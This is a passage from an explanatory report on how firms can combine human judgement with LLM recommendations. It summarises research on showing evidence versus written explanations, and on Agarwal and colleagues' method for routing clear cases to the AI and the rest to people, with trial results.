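Besides using forced reflection, which requires readers to supply a second view, a firm can show them the underlying evidence. In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people used the documents behind an AI's verdict less when they also had a written explanation. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* suggests this may be because an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate, whereas sources make it easier to check.

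Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which includes the fact-checking experiment, separates three qualities of an explanation: how coherent people find it, how faithful it is, and whether it helps them reach their goal, such as making better decisions. A firm that asks its staff whether they like the explanations will learn only how coherent the staff find them.

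A general warning is the same for every recommendation, whereas the evidence differs between sound and flawed ones, as in the heading of the Polish market table. A firm could therefore set up its LLM to show the source table first and explain its recommendation only when asked. Warren and colleagues' result gives some reason to expect that people would then look at the table more.

### Deciding which cases need a human

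In all these measures, a person and an AI decide every case together. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky ask in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) which cases the AI should decide alone, which it should leave to a person, and what that person should see. Their method has five steps.

1. Have the AI estimate the probability that each case is positive, such as a statement being true, and adjust the estimates until they match the facts. Of the statements rated 70%, about 70% should be true.
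2. Show these probabilities to people in a trial, and record how often they decide correctly at each one.
3. Compare this with how often the AI would be right alone. At 70% it would call the statement true and be right 70% of the time, and at 20% it would call it false and be right 80% of the time.
4. Let the AI decide wherever it does better alone, and give the other cases to people.
5. Choose what to show them. If people do better on average when they see 40% for one case and 60% for another than when they see 50% for both, show the exact figures. If they do worse, for instance because exact figures make them stop trying, show something vaguer.

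The method doesn't need a theory of why people follow or ignore advice, because the accuracy measured in the second step already includes the effects of any bias or laziness. But it assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she sees, so someone who sees 60% should do equally well whether or not the AI is deciding other cases by itself.

The researchers tried this on statements drawn from Wikipedia, which people had to classify as true or false. GPT-4o, which had no internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each right answer and a chance of winning $20. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. When the AI put the chance of truth at about 81%, people who saw that figure were right 79% of the time, so they would have done better to follow the AI. When the figure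 was 57%, they were right 64% of the time, clearly better than the AI alone. The best rule was to let the AI decide whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%.

In the second stage, 2,000 new participants worked under five arrangements. The table also includes the AI alone for comparison. The last column gives people's average time per statement across all statements, including those the AI decided.

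| | Right answers | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| **People alone** | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| **People see the AI's probability** | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| **People see one of three rough levels** | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| **AI alone** | 73.3% | none |
| **AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest without its probability** | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| **AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest with its probability** | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

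Dividing the statements between people and the AI gave better results than having them decide every statement together, and took less than half the time. Once the AI had taken the clear cases, showing people its probabilities for the rest added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. Almost all the benefit of combining people and the AI came from assigning each the right cases. If people must make every decision, as the law sometimes requires, showing them the probability adds 3.4 points, and three rough levels work as well as exact figures.

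People lost accuracy on the clear cases because they gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people judged the AI's reliability about correctly but trusted their own findings too much. Of the statements that people called definitely false, 29% were true. A warning that AI makes mistakes would probably have made people underweight the AI even more. When the AI decided the clear cases alone, the share of right answers went up, even though overreliance by the usual measure rose to 100% because nobody was there to override the AI's errors.

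Participants saw a probability with no written argument, which may be one reason they were not too easily persuaded. The result would also differ if the AI already had all the information people have. Agarwal and colleagues cite Dreyfuss and Hoong, who studied that situation and found that a simple recommendation worked better than the full probability.

Human judgement also added little accuracy for the time it took. Compared with the AI alone, the best arrangement gained 1.6 right answers per 100 statements and took about 33 minutes of people's time, or roughly 20 minutes for each extra right answer. That time is well spent if a mistake costs €1,000, but not if it costs €5. A current model with web access would probably answer more statements with high confidence and leave fewer to people, so a firm would have to measure the cut-offs again whenever it changed models.

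The Danish firm could use this method for warranty claims, which arrive by the thousand and eventually turn out to be valid or not. It should still send people a random few of the claims that the LLM would decide alone, since otherwise it would not find out if the LLM became less accurate. The firm cannot use the method for Poland, because it has no record of similar decisions to help it work out when the LLM is right. But it can divide the work within the analysis. The LLM can add up the costs and compare rivals' prices, where errors are rare and easy to trace, and the director can spend her hour on the market figure, on which the whole forecast depends.
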